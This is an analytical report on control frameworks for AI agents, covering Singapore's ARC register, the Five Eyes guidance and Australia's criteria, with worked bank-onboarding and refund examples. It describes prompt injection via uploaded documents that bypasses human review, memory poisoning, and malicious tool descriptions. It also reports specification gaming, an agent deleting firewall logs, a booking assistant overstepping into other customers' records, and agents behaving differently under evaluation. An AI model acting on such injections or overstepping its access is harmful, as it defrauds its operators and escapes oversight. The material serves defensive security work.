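The addendum advises organisations to consider all the baseline controls first, then add the controls for each capability the agent has. The refund agent's owner would go through every baseline control, add the controls for sending messages and making payments, and skip those for running code. This order makes sense because someone who started with the capabilities might never get to a dull but necessary control, such as keeping an inventory of software components.

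The addendum's rule is weaker than NIST's because organisations need only "consider" the baseline controls. An organisation can reject a control after considering it, and no official will ask why, because the whole document is voluntary. The threat tags do make it easier for an organisation to write down its reason if it chooses to.

The addendum is stricter about agents that organisations buy as an online service. The customer usually can't change such an agent's architecture or inspect its logs. According to Baker McKenzie, the customer can use the threat model to raise specific concerns with the vendor and ask for mitigations or information about existing controls. If the weakness remains, the addendum calls for formal risk acceptance, which keeps the customer from accepting the risk by default because the vendor was slow to reply. A buyer with little bargaining power may still have to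 accept the risk without getting the product changed.

### Tracing taint through client onboarding

The agency illustrates its method with coding assistants, fraud detection and automated client onboarding, in which an institution checks a new customer before opening an account. A simplified onboarding system at a bank shows how the steps work together.

Suppose a company applies for an account and uploads its registration papers. An agent reads them and writes a summary of who owns the company. The agent searches the public company register and a sanctions list, then rates the applicant as low, medium or high risk. Low-risk applicants get an account automatically. A compliance officer reviews the others, working from the agent's summary.

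The sequence is fixed, so the agent's autonomy is moderate, and the bank can trace the data in order:

1. The uploaded papers are tainted, because the applicant controls every word in them.
2. The summary is tainted, because the model wrote it after reading the papers.
3. The register and the sanctions list are more trustworthy, but the search terms came from the summary. If the papers lead the agent to search for the wrong owner, the sanctions list will truthfully return no match.
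4. The risk rating is tainted, because it depends on the summary and the searches.
5. The rating decides whether the compliance officer sees the case at all.

The last step is the serious weakness. An applicant could hide an instruction in the papers to rate the company as low risk, which could get an account opened and prevent the human review meant to catch the instruction. The bank would still list human oversight among its controls, even though the applicant could avoid it.

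The bank can break this chain without making the model more resistant to injection. Ordinary software could take the company's registration number from a form field and retrieve the owners directly from the register. It could then search the sanctions list for those names and send the case to an officer whenever the register shows a warning sign such as foreign ownership or a company less than a year old. The officer should see the original papers next to the summary. The model's rating could then add cases to the officer's queue but never remove them.

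The agent in this example can read files, search outside sources and open accounts. Opening accounts calls for the most protection. The bank might prefer to remove that capability, since an agent that only prepared a file for an officer to decide on would need fewer additional controls.

### A coverage matrix

Given a table that maps controls to threats, one can look for the smallest group of controls that together address every threat. Mathematicians call this the set cover problem, where each control corresponds to the set of threats it addresses.

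The matrix below does this for the onboarding system, assuming the agent keeps notes from earlier applications. Its five rows are types of control that Baker McKenzie lists from the addendum, and its columns are seven of OWASP's threats. A mark means the control could plausibly prevent or reveal the threat. The marks are illustrative and are not the agency's own tags. Most follow Sotiropoulos's list of key mitigations, which includes validating data before it enters memory, approving individual actions and watching for unexpected tool use.

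| Control | T1 Memory | T2 Tools | T3 Privileges | T6 Goals | T8 Tracing | T9 Identity | T10 Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Input and output validation | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Human approval | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Segmentation | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | |
| Logging and monitoring | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |

Segmentation keeps parts of the system apart so that, for example, notes about one applicant can't enter the agent's work on another. Logging has a mark for T10 because a sudden rise in cases awaiting review would show up in the records.

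The smallest set of controls that addresses all seven threats consists of access controls, logging and monitoring, and validation. The first two are required because only access controls address T9 and only logging and monitoring addresses T8 and T10. Together they also address T2 and T3, which leaves T1 and T6, and validation is the only control marked for both. No other set of three covers all seven threats. On this calculation, human approval and segmentation are unnecessary.

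### Why the smallest cover is a poor baseline

The bank would be unwise to drop those two controls. Without them, its only protection against a changed goal (T6) is validation, which can't reliably recognise an instruction hidden in ordinary prose. Validation has a tick for T6 in the matrix because a filter will catch some attacks, but the tick looks the same as the one for access controls against T9.

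A control can earn its tick and still leave a large risk. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious documents and attempts are independent. An attacker who submits 20 applications then has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of getting at least one past the filter. A real attacker would probably do better by learning from each rejection.

Together, access controls, human approval, segmentation and logging also address all seven threats without validation. This set has one more control but is probably safer, because it does not depend on recognising malicious text. Choosing the fewest controls rules it out and favours controls with many ticks, but a control may have many ticks only because it is general and does a little against every threat.

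Controls can also fail together. Suppose the filter misses 10% of malicious documents and the compliance officer, working alone, would also miss 10%. If the two fail independently, about 1% of malicious documents get past both. But if the officer sees only a summary written by a model that the document has already manipulated, nearly everything that gets past the filter may get past the officer too, and the combined failure rate could be close to 10%. Sotiropoulos describes a similar failure in which a poisoned memory entry leads an agent to tell a finance employee that a fraudulent payment meets company policy, and the employee approves it.

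Other shared causes are harder to see in a table. If the agent's account can alter the logs, someone who takes over the account defeats both access controls and logging. Two filters built on the same language model may well miss the same phrasing.

Another limitation of logging is that it mostly works after the event. It would help the bank find out how a sanctioned company obtained an account, but the company might have moved its money by then. A matrix that separated prevention from detection would show that nothing in the smallest cover prevents T10, because records of a growing queue would alert the bank without reducing the officer's workload.

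A stricter test requires two controls for every threat wherever the matrix offers two. T1 then needs both validation and segmentation, and T6 needs both validation and human approval. Access controls are still the only option for T9, and logging is still the only option for T8 and T10. All five controls are therefore necessary, including segmentation and human approval, which the smallest cover left out. The test is still crude, because a second control adds little if it shares the first one's weakness. The bank should check that at least one control in each pair works without relying on a language model's judgement.

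The same test shows that three threats are each covered by only one control. For T8, the bank could send a copy of every log to a store that the agent's account cannot write to. For T9, it could verify the identity of the company's directors through a separate channel, such as a video call. For T10, it could limit how many cases an officer may decide in a day and let the rest wait.

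## Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework: from 46 risks to a required set

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, on which the Cyber Security Agency's addendum draws, is the fullest published derivation of controls for agents. According to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, GovTech's Responsible AI team develops ARC with feedback from the digital ministry and the Cyber Security Agency. The document explains how the team identifies each risk, which controls it recommends, and how an organisation can decide which of them it needs. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls.

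### How a risk enters the register

Khoo and colleagues define each risk by the part of the system where it starts, the way that part fails, and the harm that follows. They call these parts "elements" and sort them into three groups.

| Group | Elements | Risks in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Model, tools, instructions, memory | 11 |
| Design | Connections between agents, roles and access controls, monitoring | 7 |
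| Capabilities | 13 kinds of action or skill, such as running code, searching the internet and making business transactions | 28 |

The 18 component and design risks form a common base for all agents. A capability risk applies only to agents that have the capability.

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework uses capabilities rather than individual tools because a list of controls for each tool would be too detailed and would soon be out of date. Many search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read and change code.

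An element can fail in three ways: the agent performs poorly or is misaligned, an outsider manipulates the agent, or a tool or resource the agent relies on malfunctions. ARC therefore covers failures that involve no attacker, such as the invoice agent's renewal, as well as attacks.

The framework calls the harm a hazard and places it in one of nine categories. Four cover security hazards, such as damage to data or unauthorised access, and five cover safety hazards, such as crime, discriminatory content and misinformation.

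For example, an agent that searches the internet (the element) may read a page that an attacker has written to manipulate it (the failure mode). This can lead to almost any of the nine hazards. The framework lists this risk as RISK-034, prompt injection via malicious websites.

Twenty elements and three failure modes give 60 pairs, some of which make no sense. The paper gives the example of a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. It suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or a real case, and says that every risk in the register has such support.

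This test excludes speculation, but also new kinds of attack until somebody has demonstrated them. GovTech does allow a risk into the register before anyone knows an effective control for it. The team building an agent must then decide whether it can accept that risk.

### Three levels of control

For each risk, the authors look for measures that make it less likely or less harmful. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* suggests asking how to limit what the agent can reach, block attacks in advance, notice failures early and deter attackers from probing. Each control must address at least one risk in the register, and somebody must be able to check whether a team has implemented it.

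GovTech then assigns each control a level according to how critical it is. The register in the paper by Khoo and colleagues contains the following numbers at each level:

| Level | What a team must do | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, cardinal | Adopt it as it is; it "cannot be waived" | 47 | Log all model inputs and outputs; put delimiters around untrusted text; run generated code in isolation |
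| 1, standard | Adopt it or adapt it sensibly | 29 | Give agents minimum permissions; give each agent its own identity |
| 2, best practice | Consider it, especially for high-risk systems | 12 | Keep personal data from agents that do not strictly need it; use fraud detection on proposed payments |

More than half of the controls are therefore at the level that allows no exceptions.

Some of the level assignments are hard to justify. Delimiters, which a model may ignore, are at Level 0, as are filters that try to detect prompt injection. Minimum permissions limit the damage even if the model is fooled, yet they are only at Level 1. The control that keeps personal data away from agents is at Level 2. David C's advice to rely on safeguards outside the model would suggest nearly the opposite order.

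GovTech may have used one scale to rate both how important a control is and whether teams can adopt it "as is". Least privilege always needs adapting to the agent, so no team could adopt it "as is", however important it is. But a team that treats the levels as priorities will start with delimiters and may never restrict the agent's permissions.

The register also contains two versions of the same control at different levels. The Level 1 version requires human approval for high-impact actions, and the Level 0 version requires human confirmation for high-impact or irreversible tool actions. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* reproduces the register with longer descriptions, in which both controls cover financial transactions and external communications. The shop could let small refunds through automatically under the Level 1 version, but the Level 0 version would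 require a person to confirm every refund and email, which would leave the agent with little practical use.

### Which risks count as relevant

A team scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* uses financial loss as a guide to impact. A loss below $10,000 scores 2, $10,000 to $100,000 scores 3, and up to $1 million scores 4. Larger losses score 5, as does major irreversible harm to people. A likelihood score of 2 means the risk needs specific conditions or insider knowledge, 4 means people have seen it in comparable systems, and 5 means it is almost certain to happen.

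The organisation sets a threshold, and the team needs controls only for the risks that reach it. GovTech offers three examples:

- **Conservative**, for sectors such as health care, finance and government: both scores are at least 3, or impact is at least 4 whatever the likelihood.
- **Moderate**, for businesses such as online shops: both scores are at least 3.
- **Aggressive**, for internal tools and young start-ups: impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 whatever the likelihood.

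The grid below shows which of the 25 combinations of scores count as relevant under the conservative (C), moderate (M) and aggressive (A) rules.

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact 5** | C, A | C, A | C, M, A | C, M, A | C, M, A |
| **Impact 4** | C | C | C, M, A | C, M, A | C, M, A |
| **Impact 3** | – | – | C, M | C, M | C, M |
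| **Impact 2** | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Impact 1** | – | – | – | – | – |

The conservative rule keeps 13 combinations of impact and likelihood, the moderate rule 9 and the aggressive rule 8. Although the moderate rule keeps more combinations overall than the aggressive rule, it is laxer in the top row. A start-up following the aggressive rule must deal with a risk that has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, which could cost more than $1 million, but an online shop following the moderate rule may ignore it.

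This is probably an oversight, and it is easy to fix. If the moderate rule also kept every risk with an impact of 5, it would cover 11 combinations, including all 8 that the aggressive rule covers.

GovTech's guide for developers uses yet another rule, which gives the threshold as 3 × 3 and keeps only risks that score higher. If that means multiplying the two scores, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10 and is kept, while a risk with two 3s scores 9 and is dropped. The moderate rule would drop the first risk and keep the second. An organisation can avoid this confusion by publishing a grid like the one above, with the relevant cells marked.

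### The two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary agents. The first, Researcher, takes a question from a user, plans the research, searches the web and writes a report. They say 38 risks apply to it. With a threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of these risks are relevant and lead to 17 controls.

The second agent, Vibe Coder, lets people without technical training build web apps by describing them. It writes and runs code, manages files and puts the finished app on a test server. The authors find 48 applicable risks and treat 25 as relevant because they score at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. One is the deletion of files or database tables, which they score 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, citing a case at the coding company Replit. They do not say how many controls the 25 risks require.

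These figures do not match the register. Vibe Coder cannot have 48 applicable risks when the register contains only 46. Researcher's list of 10 relevant risks includes RISK-053 and RISK-054, which do not exist. It also includes a risk that comes from controlling a computer's screen and mouse, which Researcher cannot do.

The paper's appendix scores Researcher's risks one by one, and its figures are different:

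| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable risks | 38 | 28 rows, with RISK-018 twice and RISK-014 missing |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 9 |
| Relevant risks in both lists | 3 | 3 |
| Controls | 17 | 17, by looking up the 9 risks in the register |

The register supports the appendix. Researcher has 28 risks, made up of the 18 common to every agent, two for planning, six for the content it generates and two for internet access. The nine relevant risks have 17 different controls in total, so the main text's figure of 17 is correct, although the list of risks beside it is wrong.

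The main text probably describes an earlier, longer register. Khoo and colleagues write that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. The two agents have 48 and 38 risks in total, so they must have 20 and 10 capability risks, plus 28 that they share. The published register has 18 shared risks. The conference proceedings version, which omits the appendices, still has the old figures.

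With the scores in the appendix, the moderate and conservative rules keep the same nine risks as the paper's own threshold, and the aggressive rule keeps eight. The choice of rule makes almost no difference here because nearly every risk has either two high scores or at least one very low one. For an agent like this, a reviewer should spend more time on the scores than on the threshold.

### Controls listed under the wrong risk

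Many controls in the register appear under the wrong risk, usually the one just before the risk they address. This is a more serious fault than the wrong totals, which are mostly embarrassing. For example, the control for declining requests for medical or legal advice appears under offensive content, but it belongs under the next risk, unqualified advice. LatticeFlow AI's copy of the register has the same arrangement.

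When a team drops a risk, it also drops the controls listed under it. Researcher is supposed to produce accurate reports, and the authors rate false content 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. But the control that calls for methods to reduce hallucination is listed under the risk of leaking personal information, which they judge not relevant. Researcher's 17 controls therefore include a warning to users about hallucination but omit the one meant to reduce it. They also include a limit on computer use, a capability Researcher lacks.

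The refund agent would also be poorly protected against its main threat, an email with hidden instructions. The closest entry in the register is RISK-044, prompt injection via malicious files or data. Its only two controls are to prefer search results from reputable websites and to log the health of the system. The register lists the filter for detecting injected instructions only under malicious websites, a risk that does not apply because the agent does not browse. GovTech clearly does not intend this gap, because it says elsewhere that such filters also help with memory and internal files.

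A table that links controls to threats helps justify omissions only if the links are correct. Until GovTech corrects the register, the shop should read all 88 controls and decide for itself which risks each one addresses.

### Scoring two risks for the refund agent

GovTech names online retail as a case for the moderate rule, so the shop can start there.

RISK-032 is the unauthorised execution of business transactions. Suppose an attacker sends 150 emails over a weekend and each one triggers a false refund at the $200 limit. The shop loses $30,000, which scores 3 for impact. Anyone can email the shop, and researchers have hijacked comparable agents, so 4 seems a fair score for likelihood. The risk is relevant under the moderate and conservative rules but not the aggressive one.

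Suppose the shop already has its daily ceiling of $1,000. The weekend's loss cannot exceed $2,000, so the impact falls to 2 and the risk is no longer relevant under any of the three rules. The shop's assessment would contain no reason to keep the ceiling, although the low score depends on it. The shop should therefore score the risk without the ceiling to decide which controls it needs, then score it again with the ceiling to find the residual risk.

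RISK-043 is the exposure of sensitive data through a file or database. A leak of the whole order database might cost the shop $300,000 in legal fees, notices to customers and lost business, which rates an impact of 4. If the agent can look up an order only by its number, an attacker needs a list of valid numbers to collect records in bulk. That suggests a likelihood of 2, so the moderate rule drops the risk.

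If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, however, an attacker can guess the numbers, so the likelihood rises to at least 3 and the risk stays relevant under the moderate rule. Whether ARC requires the shop to protect its customer database under that rule therefore depends on how it numbers orders, and the shop should record the numbering method next to the score. Under the conservative rule, the risk is relevant either way.

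### Does a Level 0 control apply when its risk drops out?

GovTech describes Level 0 controls as ones that "cannot be waived", which suggests that they still apply when the score is low. Khoo and colleagues also say that the component and design elements guarantee minimum standards for all agents.

The procedure suggests instead that Level 0 controls are required only when their risks reach the threshold. A team looks up controls only for those risks, and GovTech Singapore's *Comparison to other frameworks* says that the thresholds determine "minimum control sets". The required controls for Researcher follow this procedure. The register lists 24 different Level 0 controls under the 28 risks that apply to Researcher, but only 10 of them are among its 17 required controls. The 14 left out include choosing a model from a trusted developer, keeping access tokens narrow, reviewing logs regularly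 and testing safety before release. If Level 0 controls applied regardless of the scores, Researcher would need 31 controls instead of 17.

In some cases the reasoning is circular. Researcher gets a low likelihood score of 1 for untrusted text in its instructions because it already puts delimiters around such text. That score excludes the risk, and with it the Level 0 control that requires delimiters, so a developer could later remove them without breaking any rule. The same problem affects the model, which gets a low score because it comes from a trusted provider.

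An organisation that adopts ARC has to decide this itself. The safer policy is to apply a Level 0 control whenever the agent has the relevant element or capability, and to use the scores only for Levels 1 and 2. The shop could still ignore the Level 0 controls for running code, because its agent doesn't run any.

That policy would be hard to follow with the present list. One Level 0 control requires all agent-generated code to be reviewed before execution. If a person has to do the review, Vibe Coder cannot serve its intended users, who cannot read code. A rule without exceptions works best for a short list of controls that nobody has a good reason to omit, and a list of 47 controls is too long for that.

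### Comply or explain

A footnote in GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* recommends that an organisation's governance team take a comply-or-explain approach to the technical controls. Developers would adopt each control for a relevant risk or write down why they have not. The footnote makes no exception for Level 0, which seems to conflict with the statement that Level 0 controls "cannot be waived". The most sensible reading is that Level 0 controls are mandatory and that explanations are for omitted Level 1 controls, since teams only have to consider Level 2 controls.

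The footnote does not set a standard for the explanation. NIST at least expects a defensible reason and the approval of responsible officials. Under ARC, a central governance team validates and audits what developers declare, so it can reject a poor explanation, but each organisation has to decide which explanations are acceptable.

The shop could usefully explain its departure from the Level 1 control that requires a user to confirm every business transaction. It could write that it does not ask a user to confirm refunds under $100 because the payment service checks the order, the price and the customer's card, and the daily ceiling limits losses to $1,000. The head of finance would sign to accept that loss. If the shop wrote only that "confirmation would slow the service", the governance team would have nothing to check.

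ARC also calls for a reason earlier, when risks are scored. In the appendix, the authors justify each score in a sentence or two, including the scores that remove a risk. A governance team should review these justifications as carefully as the explanations for missing controls, because one low score can remove several controls at once.

### Adapted controls

An organisation that lacks the equipment for a control can adapt it, but GovTech asks that the alternative reduce the risk to a similar degree. This is close to NIST's definition of a compensating control. GovTech publishes several examples of such alternatives.

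A company that requires human approval of high-impact actions could have a manager approve transactions above $1,000 and changes to more than 100 records, and a director approve transactions above $10,000. Lower-risk actions would go through with a notification. A financial firm could instead require two approvals for every transaction and a text-message confirmation for those above $50,000.

The shop could not safely copy the first example. Its agent never refunds more than $200 at a time, so no refund would reach a manager. The shop also needs a threshold for the total refunded each day.

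Another example is logging all of the model's inputs and outputs, a Level 0 control that teams are supposed to adopt as it is. An organisation with a central log system would keep the records there for 90 days. A small organisation without one could write them to files each day and have its security team read them once a week. The second method gives less protection, although GovTech can argue that both organisations still log everything and only the method differs. With weekly reading, the shop might not notice a series of false refunds for seven days and could lose $7,000 even with the daily ceiling.

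GovTech's example for filtering harmful output is weaker still. An organisation that cannot afford a commercial service could use a list of forbidden keywords and an open-source toxicity detector while it plans to buy something better. A keyword list misses anything phrased in an unexpected way. Planning to replace these stopgaps is sensible, but the team should record the residual risk until they are replaced.

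### What evidence supports ARC?

Khoo and colleagues write in their comparison with other frameworks that ARC has "no empirical evaluation yet" and that OWASP's guidance has had no formal evaluation either. GovTech also acknowledges that it lacks operational data from deployed systems. The research and cases behind the register support the claim that the risks are real, but they do not show how much the 88 controls reduce them or whether the thresholds keep the right ones.

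GovTech came closest to a field trial when it assessed a fact-checking system that its own staff had built. The system's six agents split a text into claims, search the web and an internal database, and judge whether each claim is true. GovTech scored 35 risks from an earlier list and kept 6. It dropped the risk that an early mistake would spread through later steps, which it had scored 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood.

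After choosing controls for the six, GovTech listed three important residual risks, including false information spreading from step to step. It caught this risk only because it looked again after the scoring. Any of the three threshold rules would also have screened it out.

GovTech advises organisations to try the framework on two or three different systems before using it everywhere, and expects adapting and introducing it to take 6 to 12 months in total. A pilot can show whether developers understand the forms and whether the thresholds seem sensible, but it would reveal little about rare attacks, which may not happen during the pilot.

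### The national framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives broader guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers the limits an organisation sets on an agent, the people accountable for it, technical controls and the responsibilities of users. The government launched the framework in January, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls it a living document. Version 1.5 followed in May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies.

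IMDA uses ARC as a reference but does not turn ARC's risk register into a required set. It bases its diagram of an agent's components partly on ARC. After a short list of sample controls, it refers readers to ARC and the Cyber Security Agency's addendum for a fuller list. A company can therefore follow the national framework without scoring any of the 46 risks.

ARC and IMDA also differ on what makes a control good. Like David C, IMDA prefers fixed rules in the surrounding software to controls that rely on the model, especially for higher-risk actions. It accepts model-based safeguards for problems that fixed rules cannot describe, such as harmful content. By IMDA's standard, ARC's mandatory delimiters are a weak choice, and its minimum permissions deserve a higher level.

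IMDA lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in impact. ARC's scale mentions irreversible harm to people but is otherwise based largely on the size of the loss. A leaked customer address may therefore get a low score, even though the shop cannot undo the leak.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a simpler way to choose controls. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

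Dayos sorts actions instead of whole agents, so one agent can have different controls for different jobs. It withholds the capability to take the most dangerous actions, so it doesn't have to justify omitting controls for them. The shop could likewise give its agent no way to change a customer's bank details.

Another company in the framework, Terminal 3, applies a fixed limit to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much money it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential does not allow. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so an attacker who manipulates the agent cannot make it reveal them. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither includes a comparison with an agent without these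 controls.

IMDA leaves the decision on residual risk to the organisation but suggests ways to check whether human approval still works. If reviewers almost never reject a request, or answer within seconds, they may be approving without reading. The shop could check its evening review by recording how long the employee spends on the list and how many refunds they question.

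## The Five Eyes guidance and Australia's criteria for government agencies

Singapore's framework sorts its controls into three levels, though some are at the wrong one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) has a longer list with no levels, and it also sets a limit on what organisations should use agents for. Six cyber agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published it on 1 May 2026. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US civilian cyber agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). A month later, Australia published criteria for its own government agencies that separate what they "must" do from what they "should" do.

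### Five kinds of risk

The six agencies group the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They put the recommended practices in separate chapters, arranged by stage of the agent's life cycle. For most practices, they don't specify which risk is being addressed, and they include no table linking practices to risks. Most of the matches below are therefore this report's own, based largely on what each practice does.

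Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records these as the actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection. The agencies recommend limiting each agent to the access its task needs and issuing just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. Each credential covers one job and expires when the job is done, so an attacker who takes over the agent at another time has no standing permission to approve payments.

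One design risk is a permission that the system checks only at start-up. If the shop notices fraud at noon and withdraws the refund agent's right to pay, but the software stored its "allow" decision at nine, the refunds may continue until somebody restarts it. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation for every request at a central point. They also recommend separating agents from each other, because in their scenario the attacker moves from a customer-support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

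Behaviour risks include specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Developers can test for such shortcuts before release, and operators can give the agent explicit "do-not-do" rules, though rules that exist only in the prompt are weaker than limits on the agent's permissions. In another example, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent has no write access to logs, which the agencies also recommend, it cannot alter them however the model interprets the request.

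Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. An agent chooses a tool partly by reading its description, and the agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and a standard description format that avoids persuasive language. The approved list probably provides most of the protection. The refund agent has four fixed tools, so it can't use an outsider's tool unless somebody at the shop adds it.

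In the accountability example, several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent saw only part of the task and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend a unified log of exchanges between agents, readable records of tool use, and a policy that specifies who owns the risk. They concede that full logs are long and repetitive. They recommend storing them efficiently without losing "critical information", so the operator has to decide what is critical before knowing what will go wrong.

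### How many risks and practices?

The guidance reportedly covers 23 risks and over 100 practices, but the agencies publish no totals. They name 15 risks in subheadings and describe four flaws in the text of the design and configuration category, which has no subheadings, for a total of 19. Reaching 23 requires splitting some entries, such as "identity spoofing and agent impersonation", into two.

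The figure for practices is right:

| Stage | Main readers | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 |
| Development | Developers and vendors | 34 |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | 23 |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | 37 |
| **Total** | | **108** |

The agencies add 14 recommendations on future risks, mostly for researchers and security specialists, and an appendix of 18 ordinary security measures to consider before introducing agents. The number of distinct measures is smaller, because the advice to limit an agent's access to what it needs appears at least five times in slightly different words.

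The agencies refer readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for a fuller list of threats, but warn that these catalogues focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. That description of OWASP was already out of date, because OWASP had published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the agencies include in their reading list.

### What an unranked list leaves open

The shop runs an agent on somebody else's model, so it can leave most of the design and development practices to its suppliers. That leaves 60 practices for deployment and operation, all given equal weight. They include both limiting the agent's privileges and cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code. Limiting privileges reduces the loss from almost any attack. Attestation would take specialist work and wouldn't protect against a hidden instruction in an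 email, because an agent that obeys the instruction is still running unmodified code.

The shop also has to choose between practices that serve similar purposes. The agencies recommend having a second agent check each new task against policy and setting hard limits in the interfaces that the agent calls. David C's advice would put the hard limits first, because a hidden instruction could mislead the second agent too. The agencies, which include David C's employer, don't rank the two practices.

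The Five Eyes guidance gives some hints about which practices matter most, but a reader can't derive a minimum set from them. It calls strict adherence to least privilege "critical", and its conclusion describes governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites". However, those prerequisites don't include least privilege, and monitoring and auditing alone cover 14 practices.

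Leaving the safeguards unranked has some merit. A bad ranking can mislead, as GovTech's does when it puts delimiters above minimum permissions. Six agencies writing for both defence departments and private companies might also have struggled to agree on one order. But without a ranking, each reader has to decide which safeguards matter most, and the readers who most need a baseline are probably the least able to do that.

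The agencies don't ask for a record of what an organisation leaves out either. The closest they come is a line in the appendix about using only components that the system's owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts. An operator that adopts 10 of the 60 practices and one that adopts 50 could both say they follow the guidance.

### The limit to low-risk tasks

The agencies are much firmer about what agents should be used for. In the introduction, they write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them "broad or unrestricted access". In the conclusion, they tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks.

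The first wording limits agents to low-risk work, while the second makes such work a starting point. The practices fit the second better, because they include giving agents more autonomy in phases and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only ever did low-risk work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used both ideas in one sentence when it announced the guidance, telling organisations to deploy incrementally and limit agents to low-risk tasks.

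The guidance does not define low risk. The refund agent moves money and reads names and addresses, so on a strict reading the shop should not deploy it yet. The shop could start with an agent that drafts replies for staff to send and cannot access the order database. The agencies also advise considering other solutions, including dropping processes of little value, so the shop could handle some of the work without an agent. If checking complaints about $10 items costs more than the items, a fixed rule that refunds them all may be cheaper and safer.

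The agencies argue for caution because the security of agents is hard to verify. They write that security tests for agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. An organisation that can't measure how well its controls work can still choose a task in which little harm would result even if every filter and monitor failed. Few of the 108 practices would still protect it in that case.

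The objection is that many readers are past this stage. The agencies open by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An electricity company whose agent already helps run its network needs to know which controls to add first, and when the gaps are serious enough to switch the agent off. The agencies recommend rolling back autonomy after failures and rehearsing the response to a compromised agent, but they give no threshold for either decision.

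The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice in July on using agents for cyber defence, where a mistaken action can shut down a working system. *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, an article in the trade publication GovTech Review, reports that the directorate advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The directorate therefore seems to treat low-risk work as a starting point, at least in cyber defence.

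Another difficulty is that people judge a task's risk before they know how the agent will carry it out. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes in Australia, a task that sounds safe. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal.

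Restricting the assistant's access would have helped more here than restricting its task. If it could have changed only its own user's bookings, it could not have removed anybody else. An organisation applying the agencies' limit would do better to define low risk by what the agent can access and whether someone can undo its actions.

### What Australian agencies must and should do

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian Government on digital projects, published its criteria for agents on 4 June. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* supplements a general standard for AI systems, and agencies that use agents are expected to apply both. It contains eight statements, AGT.1 to AGT.8, which are divided into 25 criteria:

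| Statement | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.1 Governance | Assign responsibilities to agents and accountability to humans; provide human oversight; explain how the system makes decisions | Set up an orchestration layer to delegate and manage tasks |
| AGT.2 Memory | – | Manage what agents store, protect and delete |
| AGT.3 Workflow design | Define needs and goals; put tasks in order; identify guardrails and constraints; embed self-correction and fail-safes | Choose the tools; define decision points; plan for greater scale and complexity |
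| AGT.4 Data flow | Secure the exchange of data between agents | Route tasks to suitable agents |
| AGT.5 Technology | Match the agent and model to the use | Weigh up different models; choose suitable prompting techniques |
| AGT.6 Evaluation | Test against unexpected inputs; evaluate how agents interact with tools, their environment and memory | – |
| AGT.7 Tools and protocols | – | Select suitable tools; list the necessary communication protocols |
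| AGT.8 Monitoring | Monitor agents continuously | Set up a "control tower" for central oversight |

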